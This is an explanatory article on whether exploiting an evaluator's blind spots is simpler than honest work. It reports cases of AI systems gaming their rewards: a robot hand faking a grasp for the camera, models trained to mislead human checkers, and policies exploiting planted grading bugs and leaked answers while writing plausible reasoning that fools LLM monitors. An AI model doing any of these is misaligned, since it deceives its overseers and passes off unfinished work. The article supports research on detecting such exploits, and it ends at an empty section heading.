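# Is exploiting an evaluator's blind spots simpler than doing the task?

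## What is an evaluator's blind spot, and what is the disagreement about?

Developers train many AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, using scores that a person, or a program standing in for one, gives to their output. Training makes output like the high-scoring examples more likely. This is useful when people can recognise a good result but can't write down in advance what makes it good. A well-known weakness is that the evaluator leaves some things unchecked, and defects there don't lower the score. A system can therefore score well either by doing the task or by producing work whose defects are in the places the evaluator doesn't check.

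People who work on AI safety disagree about whether faking a task is simpler for a system to learn and easier to carry out than doing it. If faking is easier, training on ratings will drift towards it unless developers prevent it. If faking is harder, training should produce honest work first, and the worry is mainly about systems that are more capable than the task requires.

### How training on ratings works

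Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method the form that later work builds on. One of their motivating examples was a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that comes out high exactly when the egg is well scrambled, and a formula that is only roughly right often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula and nobody's breakfast plans. They put a person's judgment in place of the formula and ran three processes side by side:

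- The policy, a neural network that turns what the system observes into what it does, acts in its environment. Reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) adjusts it to collect more reward.
- A person watches two clips of the resulting behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
- A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. It gives each moment of behaviour a number, and these numbers are the reward that the policy learns to collect.

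If R(A) and R(B) are the totals that the reward model gives to clips A and B, its prediction is

P(person prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Whether a choice was correct appears nowhere in the calculation.

The reward model saves human labour. A policy may need thousands of hours of experience, but in these experiments people judged less than 1% of it, spending three to five seconds on the average comparison. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

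Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models in much the same loop, with text in place of video. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on curated examples of prompts and responses. They then collect human comparisons of its outputs and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they reinforce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started.

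An evaluator is whoever or whatever supplies the score in training, such as a human rater, a reward model, an AI judge or a suite of software tests. Ground truth is the correct judgment of an output, which may differ from the evaluator's. A blind spot is a kind of defect that the evaluator regularly fails to notice or penalise. An honest policy gets its score by doing the task, while an exploiting policy gets part of its score from the evaluator's errors. These labels describe only where the score comes from and don't imply any intention.

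A reward model can have blind spots that no rater shares. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting one only to comparisons from the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal, and the policy learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, so the volleys went on and on. The comparisons came from the game's own score, so human raters could not have caused this.

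### The robot hand

The standard example of a blind spot in human raters comes from the same project. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described it in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work. They wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, which was a ball in the post's animation. The raters saw flat video from a single viewpoint, which gave them no good way to judge depth, so they didn't check whether the hand touched the ball. They approved of the hand both when it held the ball and when it hovered between the ball and the camera, because the two looked much the same. The policy learned to place the hand between the ball and the camera.

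An honest policy for this task has to bring the fingers to the right point in three dimensions and close them around the ball. The exploiting policy only has to make the hand and the ball overlap on a screen, which takes less skill. It also took no knowledge of raters, since training started from random movements and the network had seen no data about people or cameras. Presumably the hand drifted in front of the ball by accident, a rater preferred that clip to another, and reinforcement made the movement more frequent.

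OpenAI dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which let the raters estimate depth. A few lines were enough because the exploit depended only on depth being hard to judge in the picture. The fake was also easy to spot from another angle. Blog posts about such exploits can only describe the ones somebody caught, so they may leave out those that are harder to detect.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes a general version of this situation, in which raters see only part of what happened and guess the rest. A policy shows "deceptive inflation", relative to a reference policy, if it raises both its expected rating and the amount by which raters overestimate it. The main result compares a policy that gets the best ratings without performing best with one that performs best without getting the best ratings. Relative to the second, the first must show deceptive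 inflation or another fault, "overjustification", which means giving up real performance to make good work visible. The theorem covers which policies score best, but it doesn't establish which of them a network would learn more easily.

### Errors with a pattern and errors without one

Raters make many kinds of mistakes, and a policy can exploit only some of them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers completely at random 10% of the time. These are idiosyncratic errors, which have no pattern, so a network could reproduce them only by memorising the individual cases. If an attentive rater picks the better clip with probability p, a rater who makes these errors picks it with probability 0.9p + 0.05. This is above one half whenever p is, and in that case enough comparisons will still show the right order.

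A systematic error recurs under conditions that someone could describe, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. A thousand raters looking through the same camera would have made the same mistake about the hand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that lapses average out as the dataset grows if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a persistent bias in one direction remains even when the raters work independently. They suggest that the strain of annotation work could cause such a bias. If it shifts the judgments of everyone who works under the same conditions, the usual quality check, whether raters agree, would not remove it. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

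The evidence of structure is firmer in ordinary ratings. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. Their statistical model treats each rating as depending on the summary's quality, the criterion's strictness, the rater's severity and how the rater uses the scale, so it can separate the rater's effect from the summary's quality. Some raters were consistently lenient, others were consistently harsh, and one kept to the middle of the scale. Correcting for these effects changed the ranking of the sources.

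So the errors are not just noise. But a rater's severity gives a policy little to exploit, because a harsh rater is harsh towards every output, and the harshness cancels out when the same rater compares two of them. A policy gains only from an error that depends on a feature of the output it can supply more of.

Citations seem to be one example. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of votes on answers from language models with access to web search, found that users favoured answers with more citations. Citations that supported the claim they stood next to had a coefficient of 0.29 on user preference, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This blind spot can be described in one sentence, and the exploit, which is to cite more, takes even fewer words to describe.

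Adding citations and length does not appeal equally to all raters. In *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers to questions about the scientific literature, the number of citations was not a dominant factor, and the preference for longer answers was less than half as strong as in Search Arena (a coefficient of 0.141 against 0.33). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that, in the SciArena votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's lead in total citations was associated with a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of winning. The same increase in its lead in citation diversity was associated with a 1.8 point higher chance. All of these figures are correlations in votes, so they show what a policy could gain, not what it would learn to do in training.

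In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with a standard RLHF pipeline and gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The models did not get better at reading comprehension or programming, but people approved their answers more often. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and by 18.3% on the programming task. The models are old by now, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to exploit its evaluators' blind spots without anyone intending it. The approval rates alone don't show whether the models picked up a few habits that make any wrong answer more convincing or learned to anticipate what a reader would miss in a particular case.

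### Item 20 of "AGI Ruin"

Much of the argument about what these errors mean refers back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. In item 20, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and he draws consequences from this that are easier to assess separately.

The claim that the errors have a pattern is empirical, and the votes on citations support it for at least one kind of error. They do not show what share of all rating errors has a pattern, and item 20 gives no estimate.

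Yudkowsky also claims that the best predictor of human ratings predicts the raters' errors too. This is hard to deny when the errors have a pattern. In the robot-hand task, for example, one predictor could base its ratings on whether the hand holds the ball, and another on whether it appears to in the picture. Both make the same predictions for real grasps, but only the second correctly predicts the ratings of fake ones.

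The list takes its title from the claim that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who give them. Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss this claim in a written conversation, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre could not see why a reward model that is slightly wrong, in a predictable direction, would be catastrophic. Wentworth replied that a reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere would be fine, and that the danger lies in regions where ratings are wildly wrong about what people want. He also pointed out that the claim is only about a system that optimises hard for ratings, so it could be true even if training never produces such a system.

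Whether exploiting is simpler than honest work does not depend on the answer. Padding an essay with irrelevant footnotes exploits its reader even if no AI system ever becomes dangerous. The pattern in the errors and the point about prediction do matter here, but the point about prediction applies only to predictors. A reward model predicts ratings, so there is good reason to expect it to learn some of the raters' errors, though how far networks do so in practice is disputed. A policy has to produce the work, which it can do without representing anybody's errors. It therefore takes a further argument to get from the claim that the best predictor includes the errors to the claim that a policy exploiting them is easier to learn than an honest one.

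### The two answers

One answer is that a system can exploit a blind spot with a short rule that saves it the work of the task. To cite honestly, a system has to find a source, read it and check that it supports the claim, but to exploit the voters in Search Arena it only has to attach a source. Attaching a source is a fixed exploit, meaning a single rule that raises the score on most inputs with most evaluators. Learning methods also tend to have a simplicity prior, which is a preference for the rules that are simpler by some measure among those that fit the data. If the exploit is shorter than the honest rule and also fits the ratings better, learning would favour it on both counts. Wentworth makes the related point that when the ratings and the intended goal favour different behaviour during training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward, so training pushes the system to pursue them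 even if it already has a good concept of the goal.

The opposing answer is that exploiting blind spots is more complex than doing the task. A policy that skips work at random will lose points for most of what it skips, if the evaluator is any good. To skip only what will go unnoticed, it needs a tailored exploit, based on a prediction of what this evaluator will miss in this case. Making that prediction requires an evaluator model, a representation inside the system that predicts how the evaluator will judge. An honest policy needs only the skill for the task, but the exploiting policy needs both that skill and the evaluator model, because everything the evaluator checks still has to be right, and a convincing fake often requires knowledge of the real thing.

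Tyre's version of this answer depends on the stage of training. Early on, he suggests, a system will have no detailed model of the rating process. Its aims will form piecemeal from specific things that were rewarded or penalised, and a rule such as not hurting people seems to him much easier to learn than a theory of the raters. He concedes that a detailed model may come later, and that training could then strengthen that model and weaken the simpler aims. Wentworth's scenarios mostly start at that later point, when the system already has an accurate model of how its ratings are produced. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what remains of the early aims by then.

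Each answer fits some blind spots better than others. A fair test is whether one can state the exploit without mentioning the evaluator. "Put the hand in front of the ball" passes, but "leave out whatever this reviewer will not get round to checking" fails because it refers to the reviewer. "Cite more" is in between, since a policy can follow it without information about the reader, but it works only on certain kinds of readers. How much shorter it is than "cite a source that supports the claim" depends on what the system already knows and how one measures length.

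## Simpler by which measure?

Whether an exploit is simpler than honest work depends on how one measures simplicity. One can measure the length of the instructions, the size of the machine that carries them out, the time the machine takes, or how likely a network is to end up following them. These measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, as a small programming task can show.

Suppose a developer trains a system to write programs and asks for one that takes a number n and returns the n-th prime. The evaluator is a test suite that checks a fixed list of values of n, none above 10,000. An honest program searches for primes. An exploiting program stores a table of answers for the tested values and returns nonsense for every other n.

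### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some fixed general-purpose computer:

K(f) = min { length of p : program p computes f }.

Few predictors can be simple in this sense, because there are few short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A learner that follows the minimum description length rule picks the predictor with the shortest description among those that fit the data.

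If the honest prime program takes 100 characters, it is 800 bits long at eight bits a character. Each entry in the exploiting program's table needs 14 bits for n and 17 bits for the answer, since the 10,000th prime is 104,729. Ignoring the few characters of code that look up an entry, the table is shorter than the honest program for up to 25 tests and longer from the 26th on. Whether the exploit is simpler than honest work therefore depends on the size of the test suite.

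The programming language matters too. Some languages have a built-in command for the n-th prime, which cuts the honest program to about eight characters, or 64 bits. The table is then longer than the honest program once there are three or more tests. The usual reply is that a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so switching languages changes K(f) by at most a constant. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the point in terms of compression, stating that Kolmogorov complexity does as well as any other computable measure of description length, up to an additive constant. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but in the prime example the change of language shortened the honest program by 736 bits and determined which program was shorter for any suite of 3 to 25 tests. Joe Carlsmith raises this worry in *Scheming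 AIs* (2023), a report on whether training might produce systems that fake good behaviour to gain power later, and finds it unclear when such constants can be ignored.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any preference among hypotheses is a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the favoured hypotheses short names. They therefore propose measuring length relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, for example, someone may need to write out the whole play, a one-line download command, or just the title if the reader knows the play by heart.

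The relevant measure for comparing honest and exploiting policies is the extra length each needs beyond what the system has already learned. "Cite a source that supports the claim" would be a very long instruction for a network with random parameters, which has no representation of a source or a claim. For a language model trained on much of the public web, it may be only slightly longer than "cite a source".

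### Circuits, running time and shares of parameter settings

Program length doesn't measure how long a program runs. The crudest honest program makes about half a billion divisions to find the 10,000th prime, while the exploiting program looks up one entry in a table.

Circuit size accounts for that work. It is the number of elementary logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes the function on inputs of a given length. A program can repeat a loop a million times without getting longer, but a circuit needs separate gates for each pass, so a short program may need a very large circuit. Paul Christiano uses this contrast when he asks whether predicting an evaluator is simpler than reporting the truth. A small circuit, however, can't require a very long program, because a program can simply list the circuit's gates.

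A speed prior is a simplicity prior that also penalises running time. One measure of this kind, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program:

Kt = min { length of p + log₂(steps that p takes) }.

If each doubling of the running time counts as one more bit, half a billion divisions add about 29 bits to the honest prime program. That is less than the 31 bits of a single table entry, so the comparison barely changes. A measure that counted every step, rather than every doubling, would favour the table by a huge margin. So calling a measure a "speed prior" doesn't determine which policy it favours.

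The last measure starts from the network itself. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) defines P(f) as the probability that a network computes the function f when someone draws its parameters at random:

P(f) = Pr( the network with parameters θ computes f ), with θ drawn from the distribution used to initialise training.

P(f) is the share of parameter settings that give the function f, weighted by how often initialisation produces them. In bits, it is −log₂ P(f), so a share of one in 1,024 is 10 bits.

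Carlsmith warns against equating "simpler" with "more probable", which he calls trivial simplicity. If a simple policy is just one that training is likely to produce, then "training favours the simpler policy" is true by definition and predicts nothing. P(f) becomes informative when researchers compare it with a separate measure, such as an estimate of K(f), and the two agree.

### Finding, representing and executing

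A policy has three costs, and arguments about simplicity often run them together:

- Finding: how much training it takes before the network comes upon the policy and settles on it.
- Representing: how much of the network's capacity goes into storing it.
- Executing: how much computation it takes on each input.

Different measures of simplicity can give very different answers. One example is the rule "say yes if an odd number of these ten switches are on", where the ten are hidden among a hundred. The program is short, the circuit is small and the answer is quick to compute. Yet networks have great trouble learning such rules by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. A network that has identified nine of the ten switches still does no better than chance on random inputs, so partial progress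 doesn't reduce the error. An exploit can be hard to learn for the same reason, if it earns nothing until all of its parts are in place.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much of a model it takes to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts of that complexity, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes up at most about a million parameters on average, a millionth of the model. He adds that a capable model needs these concepts anyway to understand its situation, so the relevant figure is the extra information needed to use an existing concept. Fifty bits are enough to single out one concept among 2^50. He treats this as a toy picture and doubts that anyone should rely on it. But if it is even roughly right, honest and exploiting policies differ little in how simple they are to represent in a model that already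 knows both the task and its evaluators' habits.

If simplicity is measured by the computation needed for execution, a fixed exploit such as attaching an unread source has the clearest advantage. A tailored exploit may have none, because it has to predict the evaluator's judgment on every input. A commenter makes a similar point about deception in response to Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a blog post against the expectation that AI systems will scheme against people. The commenter argues that a deceptive system needs more computation than an honest one because it has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but adds that this consideration might be tiny.

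How strongly training discourages computation depends on the set-up. A network with a fixed number of layers has a limit on how much computation it can do, and training does not penalise computation within that limit. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can do more computation, but developers can discourage this by penalising long outputs.

Three claims in the original disagreement are about different measures of simplicity, so all three could be true of the same policy. The claim that exploits save work is mainly about how much work a policy takes to execute. The claim that an exploiting policy needs the skill for the task plus a model of the evaluator is mainly about how much the policy has to represent. Tyre's suggestion that simple aims form early in training is about how easily training finds a policy.

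### What wrong labels cost in bits

The claim that the best predictor of ratings includes the raters' errors has an exact form in terms of description length. A rule that doesn't fit every label can still be useful, provided one also counts the cost of correcting it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the standard two-part formula:

total length = L(rule) + L(data given the rule).

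The first term is the number of bits that describe the rule. The second is the number of bits needed to recover the actual labels from the rule's predictions. If the rule gives the actual label probability q, recovering that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is close to zero when the rule is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

Suppose raters have marked 100,000 answers as good or bad, and 2% of the marks are wrong. The honest rule judges each answer correctly and allows a 2% chance that the rater's mark is the opposite. The average cost per label is then

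H(0.02) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.141 bits,

which comes to about 14,100 bits for the whole set. Nearly all of this would disappear if the rule also predicted which marks are wrong.

If the errors follow a pattern, an exception clause can shorten the total description. One such clause might be that raters approve any answer with more than five citations. A clause that picks out the errors exactly shortens the total whenever it takes fewer than 14,100 bits, or about 1,800 characters of plain text. Most errors that someone could describe in a sentence would fit easily within that limit.

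The pattern doesn't need to be exact. Suppose the clause singles out 2,500 answers, and the raters were wrong on 2,000 of them and nowhere else. The labels inside that group take 2,500 × H(0.8) ≈ 1,800 bits to encode, and the labels outside it take none. The clause therefore saves about 12,300 bits, before subtracting its own length.

By contrast, a rule can predict random errors only from a list of them. The shortest list that picks out 2,000 cases from 100,000 takes about 14,100 bits, which is about as many as it saves. A learner that minimises description length therefore gains essentially nothing by memorising the errors.

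An exception clause saves far fewer bits when errors are rare. With only 10 wrong marks in 100,000, the honest rule needs 100,000 × H(0.0001) ≈ 147 bits to specify them. An exception clause must be shorter than that, which leaves about 18 characters. A condition that takes a full sentence to state would be too long, unless the learner already had a short way of referring to it.

### More data makes systematic errors worth learning

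The length of an exception clause stays the same however many labels there are, but the saving from it grows with every new label. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and a clause of c bits predicts these errors exactly, the clause is worth including once the number of labels N satisfies

N > c / H(ε).

At an error rate of 2%, a 1,000-bit clause describing systematic errors becomes worthwhile after about 7,100 labels. At one error in 10,000, it takes about 680,000. A list of random errors never becomes worthwhile, because it grows as fast as the saving. So collecting more labels of the same kind, the natural response to noisy data, strengthens the case for learning the systematic errors.

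Marty and colleagues tested for a version of this behaviour in real networks. They trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The images also carried two clues unrelated to the digit's value. One was the digit's colour, which was easy to use but matched the label only part of the time. The other was a watermark, which could predict the label better than the digit's shape, but only if the network had learned a whole bank of arbitrary patterns.

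In one set-up, the networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. In the other, they relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. The second switch is the worrying one because the networks went from a simpler rule, which a person would have wanted, to a more complicated one that fitted the training labels better. Across many versions of the task, the dataset sizes at which the two-part formula predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with those at which the networks switched.

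Marty and colleagues measured description length by training a network on data in which only one clue was informative, then adding up how much worse it predicted during training than at the end. A "simple" rule in their sense is one that this kind of network learns from few examples, so the measure combines how hard a rule is to find with how long it is to represent. That makes the agreement less surprising than it would be for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, but the measure is more useful for predicting what a network will learn. They also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complicated rules, because the network has already absorbed much of the relevant structure. They are discussing robust rules, but the same should hold for an exception clause about raters.

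The clues in this benchmark represented features of an image, not mistakes by raters. Experiments with deliberately wrong labels are a more direct test.

### From predicting labels to earning reward

All of this applies fairly directly to a reward model, which predicts labels, but not to a policy under reinforcement learning.

A predictor is trained on the raters' errors along with the rest of the data. Every wrong label adds to its loss, whether or not it has learned any of the pattern, and each training step can reduce that loss a little. A policy is scored only on its own outputs, so a blind spot has no effect on its training until one of those outputs falls into it. If the policy tries a certain exploit once in a million attempts, a run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including it, even if the exploit takes only ten bits to describe.

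Belrose and Pope describe reinforcement learning with RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the starting model supplies the prior and the reward acts as evidence. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives an output y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is a thousand times as likely to write a certain honest answer as a certain exploiting one. The exploiting answer becomes the more probable of the two only if its reward is higher by more than β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β. In this setting the "simple" outputs are those that the starting model already tends to produce. The formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, and actual training may stop well short of it.

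A rare error can also matter more to a policy than to a predictor. Ten errors in 100,000 labels are worth at most 147 bits to a predictor, because they affect only ten predictions. But a policy chooses its own outputs, so if it can bring about the condition under which the evaluator errs, it can do so on every input. An error that was very rare in the ratings can then raise most of the policy's scores. A reward model may filter out such an error by failing to learn it, but there is no such filter when a test suite or an AI judge scores the policy directly.

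### Does gradient descent search over programs at all?

One objection is that none of these bit counts applies to neural networks. It came up in the debate over Belrose and Pope's post, which was mostly about a different claim, that training will probably produce schemers because there are more ways to be a schemer than an honest system. Belrose and Pope answered with a parallel argument about adding four-digit numbers. A huge number of functions agree with 992 training examples, and almost all of them give wrong answers elsewhere, so by the same reasoning a network trained on those examples should fail on new ones. In practice, networks do generalise on such problems. Belrose and Pope also rejected arguments from simplicity, partly because nobody had said which kind of simplicity was relevant.

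In the comments, Belrose denied that Kolmogorov complexity is the right formalism for neural networks. The reasoning is that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a single circuit whose structure, size and running time the developers fixed beforehand, so it never compares a short program with a long one. Every candidate has the same number of parameters, so a preference for short programs or small circuits would seem unable to favour one over another. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Belrose agreed that networks are biased towards "simple" functions of some kind but "would be shocked" if this had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

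The equal number of parameters is the weakest part of this objection. If a rule takes k bits to specify in a file of exactly n bits, the other n − k bits can have any value, so 2^(n−k) of the 2^n possible files follow the rule, a share of 2^(−k). About a thousand times as many files follow a rule that is ten bits shorter. Commenters under the post made this argument for networks, saying that simple functions leave more parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings compute them. This argument also answers the parallel about addition, which counted each function once, regardless of how many settings produce it.

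A network is not a file, so this needs evidence. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports it for networks that compute yes-or-no functions of a few binary inputs. With K̃(f) as an estimate of complexity based on how far the function's table of outputs can be compressed, the probabilities obey a bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

with constants a and b. Complicated functions are thus exponentially rare among random networks. As an upper bound, it does not guarantee that every simple function is common.

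The parameters here are random, and training may reach different functions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) states that P(f) is a guide to trained networks only to the extent that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian inference with P(f) as its prior. The hidden-switches rule shows how this condition can fail. Gradient descent has to reach a function by small improvements, so it may never get to one that is simple by other measures.

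The point about fixed running time has also lost force. A model that writes out intermediate steps can run for as long as it keeps writing, and so can a looped network, which applies the same layers again and again. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a direct link for looped networks whose parameters are multiples of a fixed step δ. The weight norm measures how large the parameters are overall, and developers routinely keep it down with a technique called weight decay. As K(f) grows, the smallest norm that suffices to compute f satisfies

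min ‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where θ stands for the parameters, p says which norm one uses, and "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. A function with a much longer shortest program therefore needs larger or more numerous parameters.

This suggests that Kolmogorov complexity has some bearing on networks, but it is far from showing that training finds the shortest program. The theorem is about the best possible network, and Musat doesn't analyse how training would reach it. He also considered looped networks whose parameters are drawn independently at random, and found that as the networks get larger, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. So the share of parameter settings appears not to track program length, even where the smallest norm does.

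Ebtekar and colleagues review other partial results. In wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of parameter space. Arthur Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, a particular norm of the parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is still unclear whether practical training methods minimise that norm, or whether the bias toward narrow networks extends to short programs in general.

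Belrose and Pope propose another measure, which is how sharply a function's outputs change when its inputs change a little. They say that networks favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little, and that this is evidence against scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. If they are right, the same bias should also work against tailored exploits, where a small sign of who is checking changes what the policy does. It seems to give little protection against a fixed exploit such as adding citations everywhere.

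*Solomonoff induction* (2026) is sceptical for another reason. It discusses an idealised, uncomputable method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short programs, and questions whether it is useful to treat a network's bias as an approximation to that ideal. Every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so every predictor has some kind of simplicity bias. On this view, we learn little from finding that a network prefers "simple" functions until we know which functions those are.

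The objection therefore defeats the argument that a network will learn whichever rule takes fewer words to describe. But the question is still meaningful. Researchers don't need to agree on a universal definition of simplicity to measure how many examples a particular network needs before it learns the honest rule or an exception to it, or how often a particular policy finds an exploit by chance.

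## When can a blind spot be exploited by a short rule?

Exploits may be compact because a policy can learn them without working out what its evaluator overlooks. If the policy occasionally produces an output with a feature that the evaluator overrates, reinforcement learning will make that feature more common.

### How a feature spreads

Suppose a policy answers mathematics problems, and the program that marks the answers has a bug: it accepts the correct answer, but also any negative number. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted this bug in an experiment. A policy could come to exploit it like this:

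1. The policy writes five answers to a hard problem. All five are wrong, and one happens to be negative because of a slip in the algebra.
2. The marking program gives the negative answer a reward of 1 and the others 0.
3. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average of the other four. The negative answer comes out ahead, so training makes it more likely.
4. The adjustment changes parameters that the policy uses on other problems too, so negative answers become slightly more frequent everywhere.
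5. More negative answers mean more occasions for the same thing to happen again.

Nothing in this loop represents the marking program. The network doesn't need to store the fact that there is a bug, or even that anyone is marking. The robot hand that hovered in front of the ball probably learned to do that in the same way.

A simplified model shows what sets the pace. Let x be the share of outputs that have the feature, and let Δ be the average amount by which they outscore the rest. If a single parameter z controls the feature, so that x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the basic form of this training changes z at each step by

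η · x(1 − x) · Δ,

where η is the learning rate. The evaluator enters only through Δ, which is one number. The factor x(1 − x) is small while the feature is rare. At x = 1% the push is about 25 times weaker than at 50%, so a feature can stay rare for a long time and then take over quickly. No real network has one parameter per habit, but the model gives a rough idea of when a fixed exploit will spread.

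The feature has to be easy to produce. A minus sign or an extra paragraph takes no skill, so the policy can add it reliably on the first attempt.

The feature also has to work on most inputs, because Δ is an average. If a feature gains one point on 10% of problems and loses half a point on the others, Δ = 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, and training makes the feature rarer. A policy could still gain by using the feature only where it works, but the rule would be longer because it would also have to identify those problems.

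Finally, the feature has to appear by chance, preferably early. In their mathematics runs, Wang, Joshi and colleagues used batches of 1,024 problems with five answers to each, or 5,120 answers per step. A feature that occurs in one answer in a thousand would appear about five times per step, while a far rarer one might never appear. An early appearance helps because training narrows the range of answers a policy tries and also makes it better at solving problems honestly, which leaves less to gain from an exploit. An exploit that always succeeds gains a policy 0.9 points per problem if it can solve 10% of the problems honestly, but only 0.1 if it can solve 90%. The experimenters kept only hard problems for a similar reason, since they wanted the models to explore the loopholes.

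### Planted loopholes in mathematics and programming

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two loopholes in each of two tasks.

| Task | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number | Any negative number passes |
| Programming | The full solution, with an instruction not to use it | Any program containing the keyword "else" passes |

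A model that uses a leaked answer also exploits a blind spot, because the score depends only on the final answer and not on how the model got it. The experimenters used small open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. They counted a model as exploiting the loophole once it earned more reward than the same model trained without it. To test whether a single answer relied on the leak, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

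TRACE is a method for detecting exploits that a model doesn't mention in the reasoning it writes before answering. That reasoning can look sound even when the answer came from somewhere else, so TRACE measures how much of the reasoning the model needed, rather than judging its content. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer at once, and records the average reward at each cut. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. If a model gets no reward until it has done 90% of its reasoning and full reward after that, the area is 0.1. If it can copy the answer from the prompt after 5%, the area is 0.95. TRACE flags an answer whose score exceeds the model's average score before training.

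TRACE was compared with monitors, which were larger language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it was genuine. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that were exploits with the share of exploits that were flagged. A perfect score is 1. With leaked answers in mathematics, TRACE came close to 1 and the monitor levelled off near 0.7. With leaked solutions in programming, TRACE held at about 0.6, while the monitor stayed below 0.1 because the models being monitored wrote plausible explanations for code they had copied.

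The monitors also did badly on the runs with the negative-number bug. Some models wrote ordinary reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. In one example, a model arrived at 22 and answered −22. TRACE caught this because the answers were already negative when it cut the reasoning short. With this exploit, the model still wrote a whole solution, but the solution no longer had to be right.

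In another set of runs, the experimenters made the leaked answer harder to use by replacing it with arithmetic, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. A model with seven billion parameters earned nearly the maximum reward within a few steps when given the answer outright. Each added operation, up to three, slowed learning, but the model still learned the exploit and ended at a similar reward in every version. The arithmetic also made the exploit easier to catch, because the model had to write it out and the largest monitor could detect it.

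These experiments cannot show that natural blind spots are easy to exploit, because the researchers planted loopholes that were easy by design. They call their loopholes "necessarily simplified" and expect real ones to be subtler. TRACE is also based on the premise that exploiting takes less effort than solving, so it will tend to miss an exploit that needs long reasoning. It measures only the effort needed to execute a policy. The training curves give some evidence of how hard a policy is to find, but the study doesn't measure how much of a network's capacity an exploit uses.

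In the experiments, ordinary training did find a loophole of this kind without anyone pointing it out. The loophole doesn't have to be present in every problem. Models learned to exploit it in one run where only about a quarter of the problems came with a leaked answer, and in another where the negative-number bug applied to half of them, under differently worded instructions. "Copy the ID number if there is one" is still a short rule, because the prompt shows where it applies.

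### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

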